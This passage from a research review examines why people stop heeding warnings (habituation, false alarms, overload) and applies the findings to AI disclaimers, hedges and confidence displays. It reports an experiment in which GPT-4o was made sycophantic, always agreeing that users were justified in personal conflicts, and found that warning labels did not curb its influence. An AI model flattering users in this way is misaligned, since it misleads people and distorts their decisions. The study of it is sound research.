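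The researchers had told the students to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these rules before they began, and the researchers told them they could lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps. About half the students always saw the same warning design, while the others saw 16 designs in rotation. In both groups, the listed permissions varied from app to app.

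At the start, students in both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the rate had fallen to 55% with the fixed design and 76% with the changing designs. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, far fewer than participants in the scanner.

According to the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning with the fixed design lowered the odds of rejecting a risky app by only about 2.7%. But after 71 warnings, the average number a student saw, a typical student's odds would have fallen from about 8 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1, or from an 89% chance of rejecting the app to 54%. With the changing designs, each warning lowered the odds by about 1.2%. Students were also more likely to reject a risky app after a break of at least a day, though this result was only just statistically significant.

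These figures show how often students heeded the warnings, but the experiment didn't record where they looked. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues reply that this was true of both groups, yet the group with changing designs continued to reject most of the risky apps. That is a good argument that appearance mattered, but it doesn't fully exclude learning from false alarms, because students may have treated an unfamiliar design as a new kind of warning that their earlier experience didn't apply to.

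Impatience could also have contributed, since students needed three apps a day and had to find another each time they rejected one. However, they don't seem to have concluded that the risky permissions were harmless. At the end of the experiment, they rated their concern about the four risky permissions at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for the safe ones. The 21-point gap between the groups most likely arose because a familiar design made students less likely to read the list. The 11-point decline in the group with changing designs could have any of these causes.

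### Notifications that look like warnings

If habituation spreads to similar stimuli, people could learn to ignore a security warning before they ever see it. Software companies encourage a consistent style for all messages, so a rare warning about a dangerous file may look much like a routine notice. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested this with 600 people recruited online, who sorted images of Batman into photographs and cartoons.

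After each image, a notification in the style of the Firefox browser reported the participant's score, and the participant had to click "continue". Half of the participants saw 14 of these notifications and then a security message in place of the fifteenth. The other half saw the security message after their first image, before any notification. Each participant saw one of four security messages or a picture of a yellow duck, which the researchers used to test for tiredness. The percentages and times below come from the researchers' statistical models. "Clicked through" means that the participant accepted the potentially risky action.

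| Message | Resemblance to the notification | Clicked through if seen first | Clicked through after 14 notifications | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for the user's location | closest | 25% | 46% | 1.1 seconds faster |
| Request to install a browser extension | close | 25% | 39% | 0.7 seconds faster |
| Prompt to save a program | slight | 3% | 3% | 0.5 seconds faster |
| Prompt to open a spreadsheet containing macros (small programs) | slight | 13% | 8% | about the same |
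| Yellow duck | none | not applicable | not applicable | about the same |

Participants accepted the two lookalike requests more often after the notifications, although the increase for the extension request was borderline. They also moved the mouse faster over the security messages, which the researchers take as a sign of less attention. Among participants who saw a prompt after the notifications, those shown the extension request were much more likely to say they hadn't noticed it than those shown either of the less similar prompts. This suggests some of them did not register the request at all.

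Vance and colleagues report no reliable change in response time for the prompt to save a program, but their analysis gives a probability of about 2% that chance alone would produce a change that large, which researchers would normally call significant. The messages also asked for different things, and people may become careless about sharing their location sooner than about saving an unknown program, whatever the messages look like.

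The duck makes tiredness an unlikely explanation, but practice is harder to rule out. After clicking "continue" 14 times under time pressure, participants may have formed a habit that they carried over to any box of the same shape. The researchers acknowledge that learning the task could have made people faster. The notifications also came in quick succession during a task of about five minutes, which left little time for recovery.

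A later article with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and another brain-imaging experiment. Habituation to notifications again spread to security warnings, but it spread less when the warnings looked different from the notifications or required a different kind of interaction. The article adds that the spread may occur even in people who can consciously tell a warning from a notification, so teaching users which messages are important may be less effective than making those messages look different.

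### From security warnings to AI answers

These experiments concern security warnings, so applying their results to AI is an inference. Some recent work uses the word habituation more loosely. In *Algorithmic Habituation*, Mladin, Rad and colleagues (2026) define their term as people's gradual adjustment to the patterns of AI systems, including changes in how people think and make decisions. They offer a theoretical framework without experimental data. A person could adapt to a chatbot in this way and still read every warning it shows.

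Habituation in the strict sense is most plausible for a standing disclaimer, such as ChatGPT's line of small print. The disclaimer appears often, looks the same each time and is unobtrusive, all of which favour a rapid decline in attention. If people respond to it as they did to the warnings in the scanner, much of that decline could occur by the second exposure. A user who asks 20 questions in an hour will also have little time to recover between them.

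But a disclaimer doesn't interrupt the user or require a click. The students had to respond to each warning on their phones before they could install an app, whereas someone can use a chatbot for months without ever looking at the disclaimer. Habituation is a decline in response, so evidence that few users read a disclaimer isn't evidence of habituation unless they looked at it more when it was new. A stronger test would also check whether they look again after a long break or a change in the disclaimer's appearance.

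A hedge inside an answer is harder to overlook because people see it while reading for the information they want. Chatbots can also vary the wording and put the hedge next to the doubtful claim, so it is less likely to match readers' mental model of earlier hedges. But if a chatbot opened every answer with the same cautious sentence, users might learn to skip it. The security experiments provide little evidence about how people read hedges inside answers.

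A confidence percentage in a fixed box is closer to the phone warnings, which had a familiar frame with changing contents. The students knew which four permissions to look for, yet those with the fixed design installed almost half of the risky apps by the end. People may therefore stop reading the box even if the number in it changes. An AI agent's approval requests resemble the phone warnings even more, since they interrupt the user and ask for permission.

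Habituation spreads between warnings that look alike, which is also a reason to make important cautions look different from routine ones. Suppose a chatbot shows a warning about a dangerous drug combination in the same grey type and position as its standing disclaimer. A user who has learned to skip the disclaimer may skip the drug warning too, even the first time it appears.

Paying less attention to a repeated message does more harm when the message can change. Users lose little by skipping a familiar disclaimer, but if they stop looking at a confidence rating, they cannot respond when it drops from 95% to 40%.

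## False alarms and overload: two other reasons people ignore warnings

The students in the phone experiment by Vance and colleagues may have learned to doubt the warnings as well as getting used to them. *Learned discounting*, also called the cry-wolf effect, means responding less to a warning because experience shows it is usually a false alarm. A third possibility is *alert overload*, responding less because there are more warnings than people have time or attention for. The term "alert fatigue", common in hospitals, often covers habituation, discounting and overload.

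Habituation, false alarms and overload can all leave the same record, in which someone acts on a warning in January and dismisses it in June. They also tend to occur together. A program that interrupts a doctor 50 times a day instead of 10 gives her more repetitions, probably more false alarms, and less time for each alert. But a doctor who has habituated barely takes in the warning, while one who discounts it because of past false alarms may read every word and not believe it. One who is overloaded might read and believe the same warning on a quieter day.

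### Learning that an alarm is usually false

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms using the threat of electric shocks. In an early study of how fear develops, Hess and Breznitz used heart rate to measure fear in 96 people as they waited six minutes for a shock they could not avoid. In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) found that after a threat did not materialize, people reacted with less fear to the next one. He also examined the timing of warnings, the probability of the threat, people's chances to protect themselves, and whether explaining the cause of a false alarm could restore credibility.

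Fear is an indirect measure of whether people heed a warning, because a person can feel calm about a storm warning and still close the shutters. A weaker reaction to a second threat could also come from habituation to repeated threats rather than from the first one being a false alarm. To separate these explanations, an experimenter needs a comparison group that receives the same number of warnings but finds that they are true.

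In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, Bliss (1993) gave 138 students computer tasks and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which they were true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% or so used an all-or-nothing strategy. Habituation can't easily explain the matching, because habituation depends on how often an alarm sounds, not on how often it is true.

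Probability matching is usually a poor strategy, although it sensibly leads people to respond more often to better alarms. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true and a person has no other evidence. Someone who responds to 25 alarms at random will catch about 6 of the true ones and make the right decision about 62 times. Someone who ignores every alarm will be right 75 times. If a missed emergency is much worse than a wasted response, it's best to respond to all 100.

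The students' response rates also depended modestly on the alarm's urgency and the difficulty of their main task. The effect of task difficulty is closer to overload than to discounting, though both occurred in the same experiment.

### False alarms in weather decisions

Weather forecasters worry that people who have experienced several false alarms will ignore the next storm warning. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested this by having students run an imaginary road-maintenance company. On each of 60 winter nights, the students could salt the roads for $1,000 or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. All but a control group had a computer aid that recommended salting when the chance of freezing reached a certain threshold (details from LeClerc, 2014, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*).

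The researchers varied this threshold between groups. A low threshold produced many false alarms, while a high one produced fewer but missed more freezing nights. Half of the groups with the aid also saw the probability of freezing. The table shows the results for the 18 nights that froze and the 42 that did not. A compliance score of 1 means that students' decisions matched the advice no more closely than the control group's unaided decisions did.

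| Threshold for recommending salt | Recommendations | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A 20% threshold is best financially, because salting costs a fifth of the penalty. When the aid used a 10% threshold, it gave nine more false alarms and students complied less. But they also complied less at the 40% threshold, where false alarms were rarest, perhaps because the aid missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Moving the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference.

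Showing students the probability of freezing helped more than reducing false alarms. At the 20% threshold, it lowered the average expected cost of their decisions from about $1,050 a night to $991. Following the aid's advice every time would have cost $920. Students could see from the probability which recommendations were close calls, so a warm night after a 22% forecast gave them less reason to think the aid had made a mistake.

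The evidence for a cry-wolf effect here is modest. False-alarm rates ranged only from 53% to 68%, so no group had an aid that was usually right. Changing the threshold also changed the number of recommendations. An aid that recommends salt on 56 nights out of 60 is close to a standing disclaimer, and students could have ignored it because it was repetitive or told them very little. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn say false alarms may be "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings.

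Evidence from real storms is mixed. LeClerc cites research in which false alarms contributed to residents' decisions to stay put during hurricanes, but also an analysis by Baker (1991) suggesting that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will evacuate again. They may remember the false alarm but still think leaving is worth the trouble, even if most warnings prove false, because staying could be fatal.

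### Why air traffic controllers may not cry wolf

False alarms are common in air traffic control, and ignoring a true alarm has serious consequences. Software warns controllers when two aircraft are on course to come too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed radar data around 495 of these alerts at American control centres. They classified 45% as false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%.

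The researchers found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts missed more true ones or responded more slowly, as they should have if they had learned to discount the alerts. These controllers did leave more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that those alerts were true. A companion analysis of five facilities, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), also found that aircraft came too close together no more often where false alerts were more common.

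Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They were already watching the radar, so they could tell whether an alert was justified without relying on how accurate past alerts had been. Bliss's students probably had less information for checking an alert.

This study is observational, so differences in staff or traffic between centres may hide a small effect. The result also may not hold at much higher false-alarm rates. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in one West African airspace over 11 months were false, so controllers there would have been wrong only twice if they had ignored every alert.

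Estimates of false-alarm rates also depend on the method. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in American high-altitude air traffic control were a nuisance, based partly on how often and how quickly controllers responded. That is a reasonable way to estimate the burden on controllers, but it can't show whether nuisance alerts make them respond less, because it already treats a lack of response as a sign that an alert was a nuisance.

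### False alarms, misses and reliance on silence

Alarm systems can raise false alarms or miss real problems, and Meyer's distinction between acting on a warning (compliance) and trusting its absence (reliance on silence) suggests that these errors do different kinds of damage. False alarms make a warning less likely to signal a real problem, so they should reduce compliance, while misses make silence less safe and should reduce reliance on it. In principle, a person could stop believing a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast, yet still assume there is no fire when it is quiet.

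Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two errors cause separate harms. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge, which went out of its safe range in half of the 80 test rounds. One group had no alarm, one had an alarm that was always right, and the other two had alarms that made different kinds of error. Participants knew which kind to expect.

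| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Failures missed | Correct silences | Average response time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 | 0.37 seconds |

The misses did harm in the way the theory predicts. Participants with the miss-prone alarm trusted it when it sounded and responded as quickly as those with the perfect alarm. But they didn't trust it when it was silent, so they kept checking the gauge. They caught 95% of the failures the alarm missed, but the checking made them worse at the joystick task.

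False alarms did both kinds of damage. Participants took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm, presumably because they checked the gauge first. They also did worse at the joystick task before any alarm had sounded, which suggests that they were watching the gauge unnecessarily, since this alarm never missed a failure. Participants detected failures less accurately with this alarm than with no alarm.

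Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. False alarms are conspicuous, so people may conclude that the whole system is bad without distinguishing between its two kinds of error. The system prone to false alarms also interrupted participants in 72 rounds, compared with 8 for the system prone to misses, so some of the harm could be closer to overload. And because an alarm sounded in nine rounds out of ten, participants may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for it. The researchers doubt the last explanation because participants were slower to decide once the alarm came, but looking early could still have been a sensible response to such frequent alarms.

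False alarms aren't always worse than misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* reports another experiment in which people did two tasks at once. A system that gave four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the other task, while systems prone to misses appeared to do harm. The harm from each kind of error depends on how often it occurs, how easily people can check an alarm, and what they lose by looking away from their other work.

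The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that flags doubtful answers. If it flags too many good answers, users may stop checking the flagged ones, but they may also lose confidence in the rest. Kim and colleagues found a hint of this loss of confidence when first-person hedges on some answers made people more sceptical of answers without hedges. If the chatbot flags too few bad answers, the main effect should be that users trust unflagged answers less, though only if they discover the errors it missed.

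### Too many alerts

The best-known evidence on overload comes from medical software that reminds clinicians about recommended care or warns them about dangerous prescriptions. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The records included about 1.27 million reminders (for example, that a patient was due a vaccine) and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions or allergies.

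The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts. The researchers tested whether acceptance rates were lower among clinicians who received more alerts, saw more patients or had patients with more illnesses.

The number of reminders per visit had the clearest association with acceptance. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. If this relationship is causal, adding reminders can reduce the total number accepted. For example, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders at three per visit would accept 14% at four and about 10% at five. Over 100 visits, the total accepted would fall from 60 to 56 to 49.

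The number of patients or visits per year made no difference. This counts against the simplest version of overload, in which clinicians ignore alerts because they are busy. However, annual totals are a crude measure of time pressure, since a part-time doctor who sees few patients in a year can still have a rushed afternoon.

Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning alerts the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Ancker and colleagues treat repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts and interpret the result as evidence for overload, since clinicians have to spend effort sorting useful alerts from useless ones. But clinicians might also respond less because they have learned that repeats are useless, which is discounting, or because the message is familiar, which is habituation.

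Many of these dismissals may also have been right. When a reminder was repeated for the same patient, clinicians dismissed it 88% of the time if they had dismissed it the first time, and 52% of the time if they had accepted it. A doctor whose patient has refused a flu vaccine will presumably dismiss the next flu reminder too, even if she reads it carefully.

The researchers also looked for what they call desensitisation, a decline in response as an alert ages. They tracked six newly introduced reminders. Only one, a flu vaccine reminder for older patients, showed an early peak in response followed by a fall, and many of those patients had probably got the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. The researchers conclude that their data do not support desensitisation.

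This is weak evidence against habituation. Six reminders are very few, and monthly averages would hide a decline within the first few viewings, like the one in the brain-imaging experiments. The new reminders also appeared in a system that already produced thousands of similar ones. If habituation spreads between messages that look alike, clinicians could have been ignoring the new reminders from the first day, so there would be no early peak to observe. By contrast, a study by Embi and Leonard (2012), which Ancker and colleagues cite, found that responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

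Other research on the number of alerts is also inconsistent. A review by van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), which Ancker and colleagues cite, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, but the override rate was not related to the number of alerts across studies. In a randomised trial of public health messages by Baseman and colleagues (2013), each additional message per week lowered the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. That trial is better evidence that the number of messages itself does harm, though it measured memory and not whether people acted.

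Recent medical literature still tends to group the causes together. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors and classes the effects as mainly negative in 30. Staff sometimes ignored alarms or switched them off. The review attributes this to high volumes of false or unhelpful alerts, which fits both overload and discounting.

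Bad timing can also lead people to ignore warnings. Hospital staff interviewed in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record to do something else. One participant said the hospital's alerts did not cause fatigue because they were too poor for staff to rely on. Discounting alerts may therefore relieve overload, since dismissing an alert takes little effort when a person has already decided to ignore it.

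### Telling the three causes apart

Each cause should have a different remedy, so seeing which change gets people to respond to warnings again can help identify the cause. This test works only if the other features of the warnings stay the same.

| Cause | Change that should restore the response | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | A new appearance | Accuracy and number of warnings |
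| Learned discounting | Fewer false alarms among the warnings | Appearance and number of warnings |
| Overload | Fewer warnings, or more time for each | Appearance and accuracy |

A clinician might dismiss the same drug alert for the fortieth time. The alert warns that two heart drugs, lisinopril and spironolactone, can raise a patient's potassium to a dangerous level when taken together. She often prescribes both and monitors the patient's potassium with blood tests.

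If she has habituated, she closes the box without taking in what it says, and would probably do the same if it named a different drug. Moving the drug names to the top in large type should make her read it again. If she discounts the alert, she knows what it says but also that the previous 39 patients were fine. A new layout won't help for long, but showing the alert only when the patient's last potassium result was high might help. If she is overloaded, she has four other alerts to close and a patient waiting. Removing those four alerts or giving her ten more minutes should help, even if this alert's layout and accuracy stay the same.

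She may also be right to dismiss the alert. Her blood tests already deal with the risk, so she may not have lost a response that needs restoring. A useful test of how she responds to alerts therefore needs some that should change her decision, such as one for a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail.

The speed of recovery can also help identify why people ignore warnings. If the cause is overload, reducing the load should work almost at once. If it is habituation, changing how the warnings look should work just as quickly. Discounting should fade more slowly, because people have to discover that the warnings have improved. In the betting game by Dhuliawala and colleagues, people remained reluctant to bet long after the AI's confidence figures had become informative again. Telling people about the improvement could speed this up, if they believe it.

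Even when a change to warnings is well planned, its effect can have more than one explanation. People who had discounted the old warning may pay attention to a redesigned one because it looks like a new kind of warning. Making alerts more accurate usually means removing false ones, which also reduces the number of alerts and how often each one recurs. To test accuracy alone, a researcher would have to replace false alarms with true ones and keep the total the same. Removing alerts at random could test volume alone, because it leaves the share of justified alerts roughly unchanged. Hospitals can't ethically do either with serious drug alerts, so these experiments have to use simulated patients or low-risk reminders.

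Ordinary records seldom reveal why people ignore warnings, because they show what people clicked and not what they read or believed. A lower override rate can also be misleading. In a study by Simpao and colleagues, which Ancker and colleagues cite, a children's hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts, and the share that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%. Removing alerts that pharmacists always overrode could produce that fall even if they had not recovered from alert fatigue. If pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always overrode, they then override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without responding differently to any of them.

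Mistaking one cause of ignored warnings for another can lead to a fix that makes the problem worse. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review, treats alert fatigue as a single phenomenon. It describes machine-learning systems that learn how each prescriber responds to alerts and suppress them accordingly, which has shown promise in single-site studies. Hiding an alert saves a doctor time if she dismisses it because it's usually wrong. But if she dismisses it because she is overloaded or has stopped reading alerts, the system may learn to hide a warning she would have acted on had she paid attention to it.

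## Standing disclaimers on AI answers

Many people think that lines such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" are useless because users have seen them too often. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, for example, blames the failure of AI disclaimers partly on habituation. The argument has three premises:

1. Standing disclaimers do not change what people do.
2. Their effect shrinks as people see them more often.
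3. Repetition causes the shrinkage.

The first premise, taken literally, undermines the other two, because a disclaimer that never affected anyone has no effect to lose. The argument works only if disclaimers influence new users and stop influencing experienced ones. Experiments on whether disclaimers change behaviour have had mixed results and were too short to show whether the effect fades.

### A warning that made no difference

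In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) ran the most direct test, using ChatGPT's own wording. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases with two possible diagnoses each. After choosing a diagnosis, students read an argument for the other one, attributed to ChatGPT, and could change their answer. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

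The average weight of advice was 0.15. Because students had only two options, this is essentially the fraction of diagnoses they changed. Kıyak and colleagues compare it with an average of 0.30 in earlier research on advice, and conclude that students already gave ChatGPT's advice so little weight that the warning could hardly reduce it further. The comparison is loose because the measure was designed for numerical estimates. But the explanation is plausible, since students rejected the advice about 85% of the time even without a warning.

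The result is less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59. From a baseline of 15.3%, this puts the rate of changed diagnoses between about 8% and 32%, so the warning could have halved or doubled the rate.

The researchers also wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so following ChatGPT was not a mistake. The trial therefore can't show whether the warning helps people reject bad advice. The warning may have made students think harder. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those with the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those without it, though this difference could be due to chance.

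### A disclaimer that helped on one task

Bo and colleagues found a more encouraging result in their experiment with law-school logic problems and jars of beans. Each of their 400 participants answered two questions of each kind. One group saw plain advice from GPT-4o. A second saw the same advice followed by a request to verify it, "as I may not have complete information about your context". A third saw uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw an argument and had to work out what answer it supported.

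The table shows how often participants followed advice that would have helped them and rejected advice that would not. For the jars, participants count as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it. The last column is the rate of following helpful advice divided by the rate of following unhelpful advice.

| Task | Form of advice | Followed helpful advice | Rejected unhelpful advice | Ratio |
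|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic problems | Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Logic problems | With disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Logic problems | Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Logic problems | Answer left implicit | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |
| Jars | Plain | 80% | 39% | 1.32 |
| Jars | With disclaimer | 74% | 47% | 1.38 |
| Jars | Uncertain words highlighted | 80% | 42% | 1.37 |
| Jars | Answer left implicit | 45% | 55% | 1.01 |

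On the logic problems, the disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the ratio. Highlighting and implicit answers led people to reject more wrong advice, but seem to have led them to reject more right advice too. On the jars, the disclaimer lowered the average weight of advice but did not clearly make participants more selective.

On the logic problems, participants who followed the AI became more confident in their answers. Among them, only those in the disclaimer group gained less confidence when the advice was wrong than when it was right.

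These results need replication. Each group gave only about 200 answers per task. The improvement in the ratio had a p-value of 0.04 and came from one of 36 comparisons between an altered form of advice and the plain one. The disclaimer also did not significantly improve the accuracy of participants' final answers.

### How both results can hold

The two experiments measured different things. In Bo's logic problems, the disclaimer group followed more right advice and less wrong advice, and these changes nearly cancel out in the overall rate of following advice. If half the advice is right, the rates in the table imply that people would follow 61% of advice without a disclaimer and about 58% of advice with one. Kıyak and colleagues recorded only how often students changed their diagnosis, so they would have missed most of an improvement like this.

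Bo's participants also had more overreliance for a disclaimer to correct. Without one, they followed wrong advice on 56% of the logic problems where they could, while the medical students rarely followed ChatGPT.

The results of Bo's two tasks may differ because people can check the advice in only one of them. Someone who doubts an argument about a logic problem can reread the problem and look for the flaw, but can't check an estimate of 900 jellybeans by counting, because some are hidden in the middle of the jar. However, participants who saw the disclaimer spent little more time on the advice than those who didn't, and careful checking would probably have taken longer. They may have used the time better, or the difference between the tasks may be due to chance.

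An earlier experiment in a real course suggests the same. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), 199 Canadian computer science students answered a difficult question about databases, consulted a GPT-4 tutor, and could then revise their answers. The tutor was often wrong or unhelpful. Students whose tutor ended each reply with a disclaimer lost an average of 0.05 marks out of 1 after consulting it, while the others lost 0.14. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

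The students with disclaimers also wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words compared with 22. Bo, Kumar and colleagues suggest that the disclaimer may have prompted them to explain their own reasoning. Many students said they would rather have a reliable tutor, or citations they could check, than be responsible for finding its mistakes.

### Warnings about particular kinds of error

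A warning may be more useful if it describes how an AI fails. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with a biased AI. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. They classified 60 samples with advice from a simulated AI and then 25 without it. The AI was wrong about every sample with 40% dark cells and right about all the others. Participants had practised the rule beforehand, so they could have caught these errors by looking carefully.

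Before the first experiment, the researchers told some of the 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest no figure. Students without a figure made more mistakes on the misleading samples as the assisted phase went on. In the second half of that phase, they made significantly more than students who had read that 20% were wrong. The two wordings did not produce significantly different results.

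The researchers also tested whether students would keep making the AI's characteristic mistake without its advice. In the first experiment, the groups did not differ significantly. The better evidence comes from the second, with 198 participants, in which a general warning about AI errors and biases reduced the bias that people picked up. In the third, the warning gave some protection, but people who had used the AI still made more errors than a group that never received its advice.

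A standing disclaimer does not show which answers are wrong, but these results suggest that a general warning can still help when people are able to spot the errors themselves. It might correct their belief about how often the AI fails, or remind them to look for errors. The students' estimates fit the second explanation better. Those who had not been given a figure followed the AI's bad advice more often, even though their average estimate of how often the AI had been wrong was the most accurate, at 22% against a true rate of about 17%. However, they were asked for this estimate after the phase without AI, so they may have worked out the error rate only after following the advice.

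People have more trouble resisting an AI that flatters them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users even when they are wrong. Their 2,610 participants each discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that always treated the user's behaviour as justified. A banner stayed above the chat throughout the conversation for three of the four groups:

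- **AI label:** the chatbot is AI, not human.
- **Sycophancy warning:** it may agree with users even when they are wrong.
- **Sycophancy warning with harms:** the same warning, plus a statement that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. Both sycophancy warnings lowered trust in the chatbot and its perceived objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But they did not significantly change how strongly participants believed they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict. Participants still felt just as understood and validated by the chatbot, which may be why its advice continued to influence them.

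The contrast between trust and influence is weaker than the paper's title implies. The sycophancy warnings lowered participants' belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than the 0.11 for perceived objectivity. The confidence intervals extend to about 0.2, and the researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would matter, so their data do not exclude a useful effect on this belief. The evidence that warnings fail is stronger for willingness to repair a conflict, at least for the warning that mentioned harms, which is unlikely to have improved it by more than 0.09 standard deviations.

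*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot persuaded people less if they had read beforehand that it was meant to persuade them. Most users learn nothing new from a plain AI label, since 98% of participants without one knew they were talking to a chatbot. People who know that a chatbot is meant to change their mind can allow for that in everything it writes. A warning that it may agree too much is less helpful, because users still don't know whether it is right to agree with them in a particular case.

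A June 2026 review by Blanchard and colleagues concludes that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to introduce but have the weakest and most mixed effects. Only three of the 18 studies in its main table, including those by Kıyak and Bo, tested such a warning, so this conclusion is based on a small body of research. The reviewers see more promise in telling people where an AI tends to fail. In one study they cite, descriptions of an AI's typical errors helped people catch its mistakes in three fields.

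### Disclaimers that sound honest

A disclaimer may also affect what people think of the company or system behind it. Some may read it as legal cover, as a few participants did in Kim and colleagues' experiment on hedges. Blanchard and colleagues note that organisations may use disclosures to reduce their liability, although the protection seems limited. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from the chatbot on its website.

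Others may take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. In Todkar's experiment, 52 people read short passages of advice about finance, health or AI. Each passage had either no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. If many people react this way, a disclaimer could raise trust in the answers it is meant to qualify.

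This is possible, but Todkar's data don't establish it. The position of the disclaimer had no significant effect on how much participants said it influenced them. The averages ranged from 3.12 to 3.40 on a five-point scale, and the 3.12 came from passages without any disclaimer, so participants reported moderate influence from something they had not seen. Similarly, in the persuasion experiment, 29.5% of participants in the group without a label said they remembered one. Self-reports are evidently a poor measure of whether people notice disclaimers or are affected by them.

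The larger experiments show no sign that disclaimers raise trust on average. Bo's participants found advice with a disclaimer somewhat less helpful, and the sycophancy warnings lowered trust. But a minority may still feel reassured, which an average would not show. To find them, researchers would have to compare trust in the same answers with and without a disclaimer, and ask people why they think the disclaimer is there.

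### Fewer medical disclaimers

While researchers debate whether disclaimers work, some AI models have largely stopped including them in medical answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put each of 500 common medical questions three times to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it said that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. A suggestion to see a doctor did not count. The share of answers with a disclaimer was as follows.

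| Year of model's release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the starting point is uncertain. Models also differed widely within a year. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. But all four models from 2025 included disclaimers in about 2% of their answers or less, and two of them never did.

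Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second figure seems too low, because averaging the results for all four 2025 models gives about 10%. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave disclaimers for 68.8% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of mammograms and skin images. The decline for images is therefore probably real but much smaller than reported.

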